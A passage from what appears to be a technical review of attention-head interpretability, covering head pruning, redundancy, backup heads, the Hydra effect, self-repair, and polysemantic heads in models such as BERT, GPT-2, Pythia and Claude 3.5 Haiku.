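Baan and colleagues then tried to make the heads easier to interpret by replacing softmax with sparsemax, which can set attention weights to exactly zero, in all but the decoder's top layer. The heads specialized more clearly, and nine of them now had a significant effect when removed alone. In the original model, only one head did, and it had been explicitly trained to copy words from the article. But the clearer specialization did not reduce the number of heads that pruning could remove, which was 43 of the 64. One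 of the few remaining encoder heads attended almost entirely to the word "the".

*Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (2023) attributes the conflicting results on importance and readability to two definitions of importance. If the other heads stay fixed, a head's importance has little to do with how readable it is. If the other heads can adapt, the heads that remain tend to be readable, but after enough retraining they no longer correspond one to one with the original heads. This distinction explains much of the disagreement, but it doesn't explain why the place-name head was still removed when Baan and colleagues let the other heads adapt.

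### Random pruning

If the remaining heads can adapt, it may not matter much which ones researchers remove. Budhraja, Pande and colleagues (2020), in *On the weak link between importance and prunability of attention heads*, removed heads at random and then fine-tuned the models (trained them further on their tasks). After fine-tuning, two translation models with 60% of their heads removed lost at most 0.15 BLEU, and BERT with half its heads removed lost less than one point of average accuracy on four language tasks.

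They also tested whether it helps to spare the layers that Voita and colleagues had found important. With half the heads removed, sparing those layers gave 29.01 BLEU and targeting them gave 29.35. The difference was similarly small at other pruning levels and sometimes went the other way.

However, Budhraja and colleagues defined importance by a head's layer or kind of attention. They did not compare random pruning with pruning by a score for each head, such as $I_h$, or by learned gates. Their results can be roughly compared with those of Voita and colleagues because both groups trained the same architecture for English–Russian translation on 2.5 million sentence pairs. The table gives the change in BLEU from each group's unpruned model, with the same number of heads left in each kind of attention.

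| Heads removed, of 144 | Learned gates | Small model trained from scratch | Random pruning, then fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 69 | +0.02 | −0.13 | −0.13 |
| 86 | −0.24 | −0.65 | −0.61 |
| 108 | −0.54 | −1.04 | −1.14 |
| 118 | −0.70 | −1.19 | −1.85 |

The first two columns of results come from Voita and colleagues, and the last from Budhraja and colleagues. When about half the heads are removed, it makes almost no difference which ones. When more are removed, the learned gates do better, although some of that may be due to differences in training. A model that starts with few heads does about as badly as a randomly pruned one in every row but the last, so the advantage of the learned gates doesn't come only from leaving a good number of heads in each layer.

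The effect of removing heads also depends on when they are removed. *Know What You Don't Need* (2020) reports that pruning BERT by importance after it had converged did worse overall than pruning it at random before fine-tuning. With retraining, pruning by importance mostly did better than random pruning. In *Losing Heads in the Lottery* (2020), removing up to three quarters of the heads of a large Turkish–English model early in training lowered BLEU by an average of 0.1, whereas removing them before training gave worse translations.

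A head's importance also depends on which MLPs remain in the model. *When BERT Plays the Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning* (2020) found that BERT needed 22% of its heads to keep 90% of its performance when only heads were pruned, but 49% when whole MLPs were pruned as well.

### Choosing heads that overlap least

Ranking heads separately can keep two that do the same thing. Livertovsky, Somin and Singer (2026), in *Complementary Attention Head Pruning for Efficient Transformers*, try to avoid this by keeping heads that differ from one another. Their method, which they call CAHP, works on classification tasks:

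1. Run the model on labelled texts and resize each head's attention patterns to a fixed grid. For every class of text, compute the mean and variance of each cell.
2. For every pair of classes, measure how far apart the two distributions are in each cell. These distances form the head's signature.
3. Group heads with similar signatures into clusters, and stop adding clusters when more of them bring little improvement.
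4. Keep the head with the highest gradient score in each cluster, and at least one head per layer.
5. Fine-tune the pruned model for three epochs.

On MNLI, the sentence-pair task that Michel and colleagues also used, BERT-base's accuracy fell from 84.2% with all its heads to 83.0% with 47% of them and 81.8% with 19%. BERT-large's accuracy fell from 86.5% to 84.0% with 15% of its heads. CAHP came first or tied for first in most comparisons, but here it was half a point behind a competing method that trains masks and weights together.

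Some of CAHP's other leads mean little, because two of the four rival methods were not fine-tuned after pruning. Livertovsky and colleagues also report no random baseline. The closest available comes from Budhraja and colleagues, who used a slightly different BERT-base and another part of the MNLI test data. Their random pruning lowered the score by 0.7 points with half the heads left and by 4.8 points with a fifth left, compared with 1.2 and 2.4 points for CAHP. If this comparison is fair, careful selection helps only under heavy pruning, as in translation.

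It is also unclear whether the benefit comes from low overlap. The signature describes where a head attends but not what it writes, so CAHP treats two heads with the same attention pattern as duplicates even if their OV circuits differ. In one heavily pruned BERT-base, CAHP and the closest competing method each kept 26 heads, but only 11 were the same. Their average accuracies on that task, five-way sentiment classification, were 51.0% and 48.4%, so quite different sets of heads can perform similarly.

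### Large decoder models

Retraining a large language model takes a lot of compute, so recent studies often prune without it. They usually evaluate the pruned model by its perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. A perplexity of 10 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

In *Magnitude Profile Pruning*, Dewage, Pensky and colleagues (2026) compared five ways of scoring heads in models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. In LLaMA-3-8B, a gradient score worked best, with perplexities of 11.1, 17.7 and 47.9 after removing an eighth, a quarter and half of the heads. Their own method uses no text and keeps the heads with unusually large weights. It did best on OPT-6.7B, but in LLaMA-3-8B, removing half the heads this way raised perplexity to 7,227. One weakness of this method is that weight size depends on an arbitrary choice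 of basis inside each head. In Mistral-7B, the gradient score gave a perplexity of 93.6 with an eighth of the heads removed but 13.3 with a quarter removed, so adding up scores for single heads can pick a bad set.

Choosing the heads jointly works much better. In *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026) froze all the weights and trained only an on/off gate for each head. The gates removed 729 of GPT-2-XL's 1,200 heads, and perplexity on Wikipedia text improved from 10.08 to 9.16, perhaps because they had trained the gates on other text from the same dataset. Removing the same number of heads at random raised perplexity to 146.82, so random pruning is harmless only if the rest of the model can adapt. When they used LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the gates removed a smaller, different set of heads.

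In models with grouped-query attention, *Prune, Update and Trim* (2026) removes whole groups of heads, looking for those whose removal raises perplexity least. Because it measures redundancy by group, one query head in a removed group could still be useful.

Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models*, removed the heads that attend most strongly to the marker at the start of the text, because strong attention to this marker suggests that a head may be idle. At a pruning ratio of 12.5% and without retraining, Gemma-3-4B's average score on eight multiple-choice tests fell only from 64.8% to 64.1%.

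They also tried removing whole attention layers. In Gemma-3-4B, removing 23 of the 34 attention layers did far more damage than removing four complete blocks (an attention layer and its MLP), although both remove about the same share of parameters. BERT tolerates the loss of attention layers better after fine-tuning. When Budhraja and colleagues removed all attention from its top three layers, its MNLI score fell by 1.1 points, but removing it from the middle eight lowered the score by 4.8.

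### Removing single attention edges

A head can also do useful work at a few positions and none elsewhere. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, therefore pruned edges, the individual links through which one position reads from another. They put a random on/off gate $G_{ij}$ on each link, open with probability $\sigma(q_i^\top k_j)$, where $\sigma$ squashes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The head then computes

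$$r_i = \sum_j G_{ij} A_{ij} v_j$$

The remaining weights no longer have to add up to 1, so a head can read nothing at a position. Training minimizes the expected number of open gates, subject to a ceiling on the model's prediction loss. The pressure to close gates rises while the loss is below the ceiling and falls when the loss goes above it.

GPT-2 kept 0.22% of its edges while its loss rose from 3.48 to about 3.50. OLMo-7B kept 0.44%, and its loss rose from 2.25 to about 2.29. GPT-2 trained on sequences of only 64 tokens, in which a head can use 2,080 pairs of positions. If the percentage refers to those pairs, GPT-2 kept fewer than five edges per head.

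The sparse models were also easier to analyse. Draye and colleagues looked for the smallest set of heads that explained 90% of a model's preference for the right answer, and this set had up to four times fewer heads in the sparse models than in the originals. But making a model sparse this way involves retraining it, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability methods, lists as the method's main limitation. The sparse model may have learned a simpler way to do the task, so a circuit found there need not exist in the original.

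### What the performance scores miss

"Redundant" in all these studies means redundant for a particular score. The score was BLEU or ROUGE for the translation and summarization models, accuracy on classification tasks for BERT, and perplexity or multiple-choice accuracy for most decoder models. Michel and colleagues also tested single-head removals on text from another domain. The effects on the two test sets had a correlation above 0.5, so a head's importance carries over only in part from one domain to another.

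Removing heads can change a model's behavior in ways that perplexity doesn't reveal. Before pruning, GPT-2-XL could continue 5,540 training passages word for word for 32 tokens after seeing the first 32. Without the 729 heads, it could do this for only 473, a drop of 91.5%, even though its perplexity on Wikipedia text had improved. Many of the removed heads evidently had some function. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro welcome the change because it reduces the risk of leaking private or copyrighted text.

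The ranking of pruning methods can also depend on the score used. At a pruning ratio of 25%, the method of Sok and colleagues left Llama-3.1-8B with a perplexity of 20.55 and an average multiple-choice accuracy of 63.1%, compared with 7.71 and 67.3% for the unpruned model. Another method, which uses weights and activations, gave a much better perplexity (10.75) but a lower accuracy (57.2%). The average accuracy also hides large differences between tasks. Under Sok and colleagues' method, accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 65.3% to 52.4%. Dewage and colleagues found a similar disagreement between scores in RoBERTa-large, a variant of BERT. With half the heads removed, two methods had similar perplexities, 45.8 and 42.2, but only the second still worked on a paraphrase-detection task.

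Other abilities remain untested. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro did not measure factual recall or reasoning over long texts, and Livertovsky and colleagues left text generation and multilingual tasks to future work. For decoder models, Dewage and colleagues report only perplexity. *Structured Pruning for Diverse Best-of-N Reasoning Optimization* (2025) does test mathematics, on 500 problems, but removes only one head at a time, and only in four layers.

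## Why removing a head often changes little

GPT-2-XL predicted Wikipedia text slightly better after losing more than half of its heads. It is tempting to conclude that those heads did nothing. But at least four explanations fit a result like this, and each makes a prediction that sets it apart:

| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Duplication: another head does the same job | Removing both heads does far more damage than the two single removals added together |
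| Dormancy: the head writes almost nothing on most inputs | Its output stays close to zero, or close to constant, on most text |
| Rare use: the head matters on inputs that the benchmark lacks | It has a large effect on a small share of tokens in general text |
| Compensation: other components make up for the loss | Later components write something different once the head is gone |

More than one of these explanations can apply to the same head. Duplication and compensation are the easiest to confuse, because in both cases the rest of the model still provides what the removed head did. A duplicate head was already doing the job before the ablation, while compensation is a change that the ablation causes.

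### Two heads that can replace each other

Suppose a model has to choose between the right answer and one rival. Without heads C and D, the rival would be 2 logits ahead. C and D each add 3 to the right answer's logit, so the right answer ends up 4 ahead.

| Heads present | Lead of the right answer | Probability of the right answer | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| C and D | 4 | 98.2% | 0.02 |
| C or D alone | 1 | 73.1% | 0.31 |
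| Neither | −2 | 11.9% | 2.13 |

If we score heads by accuracy, each has zero importance, because the model still picks the right answer when only that head is removed. But the model needs at least one of the two. The loss is more informative, though it also understates what the heads do. Removing one head raises the loss by 0.30, and removing the second raises it by another 1.81. The gradient score of Michel and colleagues would be about 0.05 for each head, because small changes barely affect the loss when the right answer is so far ahead.

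Each head adds 3 in every run where it is present, so someone who measured direct effects on the logit would have noticed both. But measuring direct effects doesn't work in general, because many heads act only through later layers.

### Looking for duplicates in the weights

The obvious way to test whether heads duplicate each other is to remove them together. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, which makes 10,296 pairs and 487,344 groups of three, and the number of combinations quickly becomes unmanageable in larger models. Comparing the heads' weights could narrow the search.

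Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, propose a way to do this. In GPT-2 small, a head's output matrix can write to only 64 of the residual stream's 768 dimensions, and its query, key and value matrices each read from only 64. Each matrix therefore picks out a subspace $S$ of the residual stream. The projection kernel measures how far two such subspaces overlap:

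$$\text{PK}(S, S') = \sum_{i=1}^{64} \cos^2 \theta_i$$

The first angle, $\theta_1$, is the smallest angle between any direction in $S$ and any direction in $S'$. The next is the smallest angle among directions perpendicular to that first pair, and so on. If both subspaces consist of coordinate axes, the kernel is the number of axes they share. It ranges from 0 for no overlap to 64 for identical subspaces, and averages $64^2/768 \approx 5.3$ for two random subspaces. Changing the basis inside a head doesn't change its subspaces, so the kernel stays the same.

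Yamagiwa and colleagues emphasize results about communication between heads, though, comparing what an earlier head writes with what a later head reads. One S-inhibition head in the indirect-object circuit, L8H10, scores highly with the queries of a name mover (L9H6) and two backup name movers (L10H1 and L10H6), and previous-token heads score highly with the keys of induction heads. To look for duplicate heads, one would instead compare outputs with outputs and queries with queries, which the same formula allows.

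Two heads can get a perfect score without being duplicates. If one head has the matrix $W_{OV}$ and another has $-W_{OV}$, they read from and write to the same subspaces, but they cancel each other out when their attention patterns are the same. So the kernel can suggest which heads to remove together, but researchers still have to remove them to test whether they are duplicates.

### Heads that are idle on most text

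Softmax weights add up to 1, so a head has to attend somewhere even if nothing in the text matches its query. In many trained models, heads in this situation put most of their attention on the first token, which researchers call an attention sink. If the value vector there is close to zero, the head writes almost nothing. If it isn't, the head adds roughly the same vector at many positions, and later components may rely on it as a fixed offset. Setting the head's output to zero removes that offset, which can do damage even if the head was otherwise inactive. Wang and colleagues give this as a reason for replacing a head's output with its average instead of zero.

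A head that is dormant on one text may matter on another. An induction head, for example, has nothing to match in a text without repetition but may be essential in one that repeats itself. Strong attention to the first token is therefore only weak evidence that a head can be removed without harm. When Sok and colleagues used this criterion to prune heads from Llama-3.1-8B, the model's accuracy on MMLU dropped sharply, so some of the removed heads presumably contributed to its performance on that benchmark.

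A head that matters on only a few tokens is harder to spot, because averaging over all tokens hides its effect. If a head lowers the loss by 0.5 on 2% of tokens and has no effect on the rest, removing it raises the average loss by 0.01 and perplexity by 1%. Removing it doesn't change the score on a benchmark that contains none of those tokens.

Real heads can have much of their effect on a small share of tokens. For L10H7, the copy-suppression head in GPT-2 small, McDougall and colleagues ranked completions by how much the head affected them, and the top 5% accounted for half of the head's reduction in loss. In a sample from that 5%, 80% of cases met their definition of copy suppression, so the head's function is also easiest to see there. Rushing and Nanda (2024) likewise found in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* that heads have significant direct effects on only a small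 share of tokens, so they studied each head mainly on the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest.

### Backup heads

Researchers first found compensation in GPT-2 small's indirect-object circuit, where backup name mover heads take over when the regular ones are removed. Wang and colleagues point out that this makes a complete circuit harder to find, because the structure researchers find depends on what they have already removed.

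The backup heads are only part of the story. McDougall and colleagues removed the three name movers and measured every later head's contribution to the logit difference before ($x_c$) and after ($y_c$). The share of the repair due to head $c$ is

$$\frac{y_c - x_c}{\sum_i (y_i - x_i)}$$

The two negative name movers, L10H7 and L11H10, together accounted for 39%. These heads suppress the right name, and they suppress it less when the name movers are removed because the prediction is much weaker. They don't start copying the name themselves. The backup heads respond through a different mechanism, which copy suppression doesn't explain.

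"Backup" may also be a misleading label. Rushing and Nanda report that, on general text, these heads sometimes move names even when no head has been removed. When given the residual stream that the name movers normally read, they also began to copy names. Both groups seem to respond to the same signal, which the name movers usually act on first and switch off. L8H10's overlap with both groups is consistent with this but doesn't confirm it.

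### The Hydra effect

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found compensation in a much larger model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family, with 7 billion parameters. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played, and replaced the output of one whole attention layer at a time with that layer's output on other prompts.

They then compared each layer's direct effect on the logit of the model's top answer with its total effect, which is how far that logit changes when they ablate the layer and let everything after it respond. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller, although one would expect it to be at least as large because removing a layer also deprives later layers of its output.

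After an ablation, a later attention layer sometimes increased its own contribution. When McGrath and colleagues ablated layer 18 on one prompt, layer 20 contributed more, while the other attention layers hardly changed. They named this effect after the Hydra, the monster that grew new heads when it lost one. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the logit of the top answer, lowered it less when the attention layer promoting that answer was missing.

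Suppose a head adds 3 to a logit and a later MLP responds by subtracting 2.1, for a net gain of 0.9. Removing the head also removes the MLP's response, so the logit falls by only 0.9. No other component has learned to do the head's work, even though an ablation would make it look as if 70% of that work had been replaced. Rushing and Nanda call this anti-erasure. A backup head shows that the model has a second way to do the job, while anti-erasure shows only that the MLP normally cancels part of the first head's output.

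At the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. Attention layers did more of the compensating when early layers were ablated, while at layer 23 of 32 almost all of it came from MLPs. These results come from one model on one kind of prompt. Ablating a whole layer is also a drastic intervention, so the 70% shouldn't be read as a figure for single heads.

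### Self-repair after removing one head

Rushing and Nanda removed single heads and used general text. They define self-repair as the change in the right token's logit minus the change in the head's own direct effect:

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}$$

If a head has a direct effect of 0.5 and we replace its output with its output on unrelated text, its direct effect falls by about 0.5. If the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$.

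Many heads in Pythia-1B showed some self-repair on average over a million tokens of its training data, as did heads in the later layers of other models, including GPT-2 and Llama-7B. The repair was usually partial, so removing one of these heads still lowered the logit a little. It also varied widely from token to token. For the same head, the repair could be close to zero on one token and larger than the original direct effect on another, where the model did better without the head. In Pythia-410M, head L20H14 has a sizeable direct effect, but the size of that effect on a given token is a poor predictor of how far the logit will fall when the head is removed.

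Part of the repair doesn't come from attention or MLP layers at all. Before the model computes its logits, a normalization step divides the residual stream by a factor $S$ proportional to its length. Removing a head tends to make the residual stream shorter, so the new factor $S'$ is smaller and everything else in the stream counts for more. For a head whose output goes straight to this step,

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}$$

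Suppose the logit is 10, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and $S/S'$ is 1.02. The first term is $0.02 \times 10 = 0.2$ and the second is $1.02 \times (-0.5) = -0.51$. The logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5, although no other component has changed its output. The 2% change in scale has a large effect because it applies to the whole logit.

Rushing and Nanda checked this on a last-layer head in Pythia-160M, using the tokens where the head had its largest direct effect. $S$ was larger than $S'$ on 90.66% of these tokens when they replaced the head's output with its output on other text, 98.75% when they replaced it with its average output, and 100% when they replaced it with zero. For a second head in that layer, setting the output to zero sometimes raised the correct token's logit, even though the head's contribution to that logit had been positive.

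The paper estimates that normalization makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect in many layers. This figure is rough because getting a usable average required capping each token's share between 0 and 100%. Elsewhere, the paper describes the 30% as a share of self-repair, which is a different quantity.

Much of the remaining compensation comes from a few neurons in the MLP layers. In Llama-7B, the neuron that compensated most for head L30H8, out of 11,008 in the layer, made up for at least 10% of the head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. The compensating neurons were often erasure neurons, but which ones mattered varied from prompt to prompt. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten largest contributors on more than 16% of tokens.

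### Why would a model repair itself?

Oddly, models can cope with damage that never occurs in use. According to McGrath and colleagues, Wang and colleagues suspected that the cause was dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network. But Chinchilla, which was trained without dropout, also copes with damage, so dropout can't be the whole explanation. McGrath and colleagues speculate that training updates occasionally break a component, which would favor models that tolerate such failures.

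Rushing and Nanda prefer another hypothesis, iterative inference, in which each layer refines the prediction in the residual stream by reducing its remaining error. If one head fails to reduce an error, a later head can. Some heads respond to their own output in the way this suggests. For example, when Rushing and Nanda added the output of L21H1 in GPT-2 Medium back into its input, the head's direct effect shrank. However, they report anecdotally that the model doesn't seem to compensate for the loss of previous-token and induction heads, so the hypothesis probably doesn't apply to every kind of head.

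In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found a related effect in intact models. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, each layer in roughly the first two thirds of the model tends to write a vector that partly opposes what the previous layer wrote. The average cosine similarity between neighbouring layers' contributions was about −0.2, where 0 means unrelated and −1 means exactly opposite.

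When Patrawala and colleagues doubled a layer's contribution, the next layer opposed it more strongly. When they removed the contribution, the next layer often wrote in the missing direction, most clearly in early layers. A model whose layers constantly adjust for the previous layer would show some self-repair as a by-product. But they caution that removing a contribution puts the model in an unnatural state, and that the next layer's response to the removal may have a separate cause. They also did not find the opposing pattern in two model families, one of which was GPT-2. Researchers first saw backup heads in GPT-2 small, so this pattern does not explain the self-repair there.

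### Larger models

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, may have run into the same problem in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later stops at "Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". To test why it attends to the first "Sally", they suppressed a feature for names of aunts and uncles at that token, only in the keys of selected heads. When they did this in roughly 3–10% of the model's heads, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic aunt names.

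When Kamath and colleagues froze the attention patterns of all other heads, they needed to intervene on fewer than half as many heads to get the same effect. They hypothesize that this is due to the Hydra effect, in which a later head starts attending to "Sally" when an earlier one stops. The result supports this hypothesis because freezing blocks that response. But frozen heads can't change where they attend, so if the intervention still needs several heads, the more likely reason is that those heads already do the same job. Kamath and colleagues mention the result in a footnote and leave a fuller study to future work.

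Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, compared the effect of removing heads in Pythia-14M and the larger Pythia-410M. They used ambiguous nouns, such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb", and measured how well the distance between a noun's vectors in two sentences predicted human ratings of how related its meanings were. Distances at the best layer explained 15% of the variation in the ratings for the 14M model and 52% for the 410M model.

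In each model, they picked heads that attend from the noun to the word that determines its meaning. They set those heads' query and key matrices to zero, then did the same to other heads in the same layers as controls. In the 14M model, zeroing the chosen heads reduced explained variation by about 3 percentage points more than zeroing the control heads, a difference of roughly a fifth of the variation originally explained. In the 410M model, the difference averaged 0.1 points across layers, and there was no difference at the best layer.

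Rivière and Trott put the gap at about 30 times and suggest that heads in the larger model overlap in function. That is plausible, but the 410M model also has 384 heads, 16 times as many as the 14M model. If each head contributed a smaller share of the model's computation, removing one would matter less even without overlap. The damage in the 410M model was clearest in its first twelve layers and gone by the last ones, so later layers may have recovered the missing information in another way. The ablation also left the value and output matrices in place, so it tests only the effect of where the heads attend.

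### What an ablation result supports

If removing a head does a lot of damage, the model depends on that head for those inputs, unless the ablation itself caused the damage by creating activations that no text would produce. Rushing and Nanda recommend either freezing the normalization factor or avoiding zero ablation to reduce this risk. The amount of damage still doesn't show what the head does.

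If removing a head does little damage, the model performs about as well without it on the inputs tested, by the metric used, with every other component in place. That is enough for someone who wants a smaller model, provided the test inputs resemble the intended use. To claim that the head does nothing, a researcher would have to show that its output hardly varies across a broad range of text, and that removing it has little effect even on the tokens it affects most, including when later components are frozen and when likely duplicates are missing.

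Rushing and Nanda think the search for circuits can still work despite self-repair, because it only has to separate important heads from unimportant ones. A few heads usually matter far more than the rest, so they are rarely misclassified even when self-repair hides a large fraction of their effect. Borderline heads are more likely to be misclassified, and on a narrow task self-repair can hide a head's effect completely.

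McGrath and colleagues raise the harder question of whether, when a later layer restores the answer, the responsible component is the one that produced it in the intact model or the one that can produce it after the ablation. In the example of heads C and D, removing C has no effect on accuracy when D is present and a decisive effect when D is absent. Both results are correct, and choosing one means deciding whether D should be present when C's importance is measured.

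## Heads that do several unrelated things

Some attention heads perform several unrelated functions on different inputs. Researchers call these heads polysemantic, and heads with only one function monosemantic.

A head that behaves in varied ways isn't necessarily polysemantic. The rhyme head in Claude 3.5 Haiku looks erratic if you read only the tokens, but induction on sounds explains why "gleam" attends to a line break. However, joining two functions with "or" also gives a single description, so a single description is convincing only if it is simpler than a list of cases and predicts what the head does on new text. Two behaviours are also more likely to be one function if they use the same query, key and output directions within the head than if they use separate ones.

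### Three behaviours in a small model

In 2023, researchers studied how a small model with four attention layers and no MLPs completes Python documentation. They noticed that head L1H4 acted as an induction head in some parts of a prompt and attended to the last few tokens in other parts of the same prompt.

They sampled 5,000 prompts from the model's training data, a mix of web text and code, and collected about 5 million rows of the head's attention pattern. A row holds the weights from one position to all the positions it can attend to. A program assigned a row to a behaviour if that behaviour accounted for at least 95% of the row's attention. The most common behaviour was attending to the last few tokens, followed by inactivity, in which the head attends to the markers at the start and end of the text. Many rows fit no category, including about 87% of the rows for two tokens that combine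 a line break with indentation. In many of these, the head attended to an earlier line break with deeper indentation.

The researchers then wrote prompts for three of the behaviours. At the position where each behaviour occurs, they replaced the head's attention pattern so that the head attended only to the start-of-text marker.

| Behaviour | Prompts | Right token ranked first | Mean probability of right token |
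|---|---|---|---|
| Induction | 120 | 93% → 25% | 0.28 → 0.09 |
| Attending to deeper indentation | 50 | 100% → 4% | 0.55 → 0.11 |
| Attending to the last few tokens | 50 | 100% → 80% | 0.87 → 0.40 |

Replacing the pattern at other positions had little effect, so the model depends on each behaviour at the place where it occurs. The current token doesn't determine which behaviour the head shows, since a line break with indentation can lead to either induction or attention to deeper indentation. The researchers suspect that models reuse heads because it saves parameters. They made little progress on how L1H4 implements the behaviours, so two of the three may still share a mechanism.

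### Successor heads

Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023), in *Successor Heads*, describe heads that turn "Monday" into "Tuesday" and "2" into "3". To find these heads, they took tokens from eight kinds of sequence, including numbers, days, months and letters. They passed each token's embedding through the model's first MLP layer, multiplied the result by a head's $W_{OV}$ and computed the logits. A head succeeds on a token if the next item in the sequence gets a higher logit than every other item. Heads that succeed on more than half of the tokens count as successor heads. They found successor heads in models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters, including some from the GPT-2, Pythia and Llama-2 families.

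A head that increments days, months and numbers seems to be performing largely one function. Gould and colleagues trained a linear readout to recover the last digit of number tokens from the first MLP's output. For 94 of 102 tokens not seen in training, including number words, months and days, the readout gave the correct last digit of the token's position in its sequence. They also used a sparse autoencoder to find a direction for each last digit, then edited the head's input with these directions. When they subtracted the "5" direction from "fifth" and added the "7" direction, the head favoured "eighth". When the new digit was larger than the old one, such edits worked in 89% of cases for the numbers 20 to 29 and 53% for months. They didn't work for days or letters, so the shared digit directions are not the whole mechanism.

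The same head also does things that have little to do with counting. Gould and colleagues studied L12H0, the strongest successor head in Pythia-1.4B, on 128 passages of general text with 512 tokens each. They looked at every place where replacing the head's output raised the loss, and sorted these places into four behaviours:

- Succession: the right token is the successor of one of the five tokens the head attends to most.
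- Acronyms: the right token is an acronym whose last letter begins the most attended word, as when "AP" follows "access points (".
- Copying: the right token has already occurred and is among the five most attended.
- Greater-than: the right token comes later in a sequence than one of the five most attended tokens, but is not its successor.

When they replaced the head's direct contribution to the logits with its average, succession accounted for 38.2% of the loss reduction, and 28.7% fit none of the four behaviours. The shares depend on the form of ablation:

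| Effect measured | Replacement | Succession | Acronyms | Greater-than | Copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | output on other text | 33% | 11% | 10% | 11% |
| Total | average output | 27% | 8.2% | 10% | 8.4% |
| Only through later layers | average output | 6.5% | 2.8% | 12% | 9.0% |

The four behaviours may reflect fewer than four functions. The head's OV circuit gives later items in a sequence higher logits than earlier ones, so greater-than may be a by-product of succession. Copying is also doubtful as a separate function, because it hardly appeared among the cases in which L12H0 raised the right token's logit more than any other head did. Acronyms are therefore the best evidence for a second function, but the settings for acronyms and succession can overlap. Gould and colleagues point out that text mentioning "the First Limited Corporation" could continue with either "Second"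 or "FLC".

### A survey of every head in GPT-2 small

The most cited estimate of how common polysemantic heads are comes from Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*. They had trained a sparse autoencoder on each attention layer of GPT-2 small, using the outputs of all 12 heads joined into one long vector. Each feature's direction $d_i$ therefore consists of 12 segments, one per head, and the length of a segment indicates how much that head contributes to the feature. The score of head $k$ for feature $i$ is

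$$h_{i,k} = \frac{\lVert d_{i,k} \rVert}{\sum_{j=1}^{12} \lVert d_{i,j} \rVert}$$

Kissane and colleagues took the ten highest-scoring features for each of the 144 heads. One of them, Krzyzanowski, then read the texts on which these features were most active, along with the tokens they promoted, and judged all ten to be related for 14 heads. The group concluded that about 90% of the heads perform at least two different tasks.

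The 90% figure is an estimate of how many heads have several roles, not how many could not be interpreted. Many of those roles were interpretable. In random samples of 30 features per layer, Kissane and colleagues could interpret 80% on average. Their inspection also identified heads that other researchers had already described, mostly without the annotator knowing about the earlier work.

The remaining 130 heads also differ from one another. In eight of them, all but one or two features were related, and in another four, the features fell into exactly two categories. If those eight were counted as having one function, the estimated share of heads with several functions would drop from 90% to 85%.

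How the annotator judges what is related matters even more. All ten features of L5H10 respond to the topic of the text and promote words that fit it. The annotator called the head polysemantic because some of the topics were unrelated, although "promotes words that fit the topic" would cover all ten features. All ten features of L8H1 copy prepositions, though not all the same one, and this head counted as a candidate for a single function. So did L9H9, which researchers had separately labelled a name mover and a letter mover. Its features mostly copy names, with some induction, which slightly favours the view that its labels describe one broader kind of copying.

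The method can undercount or overcount a head's functions. A head may have a second function that doesn't show up in its top ten features, so ten related features are only weak evidence of a single function. Overcounting can happen because each feature of such a dictionary writes in one fixed direction. Luger and colleagues point out that a function like succession, which writes many different tokens, gets split across many features. An annotator who sees only those features may mistake one general function for several unrelated ones.

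Kissane and colleagues checked the result for one head, L10H2, without using the autoencoder. The head's top features included copying digits (as in "Image 2/8 … Image 5/8") and completing the random-looking string at the end of a web address. They wrote artificial prompts for both tasks and ablated each head of layer 10 in turn. Ablating L10H2 raised the loss most on both tasks. The two are hard to describe as a single task, because the end of a web address usually isn't a copy of anything earlier. This supports the method for L10H2, but the other 129 heads considered polysemantic in the survey had no such check.

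### How wide a category should be

Oskin (2026), in *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, gives a more mechanical count, though it still depends on the choice of categories. Using 100 passages from four novels, Oskin divided the attention of all 1,024 heads in Mistral-7B among twelve operations, such as attending to the previous token, to tokens 17 to 64 positions back, or to an earlier occurrence of the current token. Oskin excluded attention sinks.

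Only one head put nearly all of its remaining attention into a single operation, while 18 were mixed and 1,005 were diffuse. The median head gave 23% of its attention to its most-used operation. But when Oskin merged the twelve operations into four families, 191 heads fell almost entirely within one family, the one that attends to nearby text.

Both counts describe where heads attend, which is only loosely related to how many functions they have. A head that links every verb to its subject would attend one position back in one sentence and ten in another, so it would look diffuse even though it does only one thing. A head with two unrelated functions could also look pure if both require attending to the previous token. One of the heads Luger and colleagues studied in Claude 3.5 Haiku comes close to this.

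### The line-width head

Other researchers had studied this early-layer head for its role in formatting text. It attends from a line break to the previous line break and, together with heads in the previous layer, computes the line's length. Luger and colleagues looked at its attention on general text and saw two more behaviours. The tokenizer splits a year such as 1776 into "1" and "776", and the head attends from "776" to "1". It also attends between the parts of long words, for instance from "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability". These three behaviours covered most of the examples they saw.

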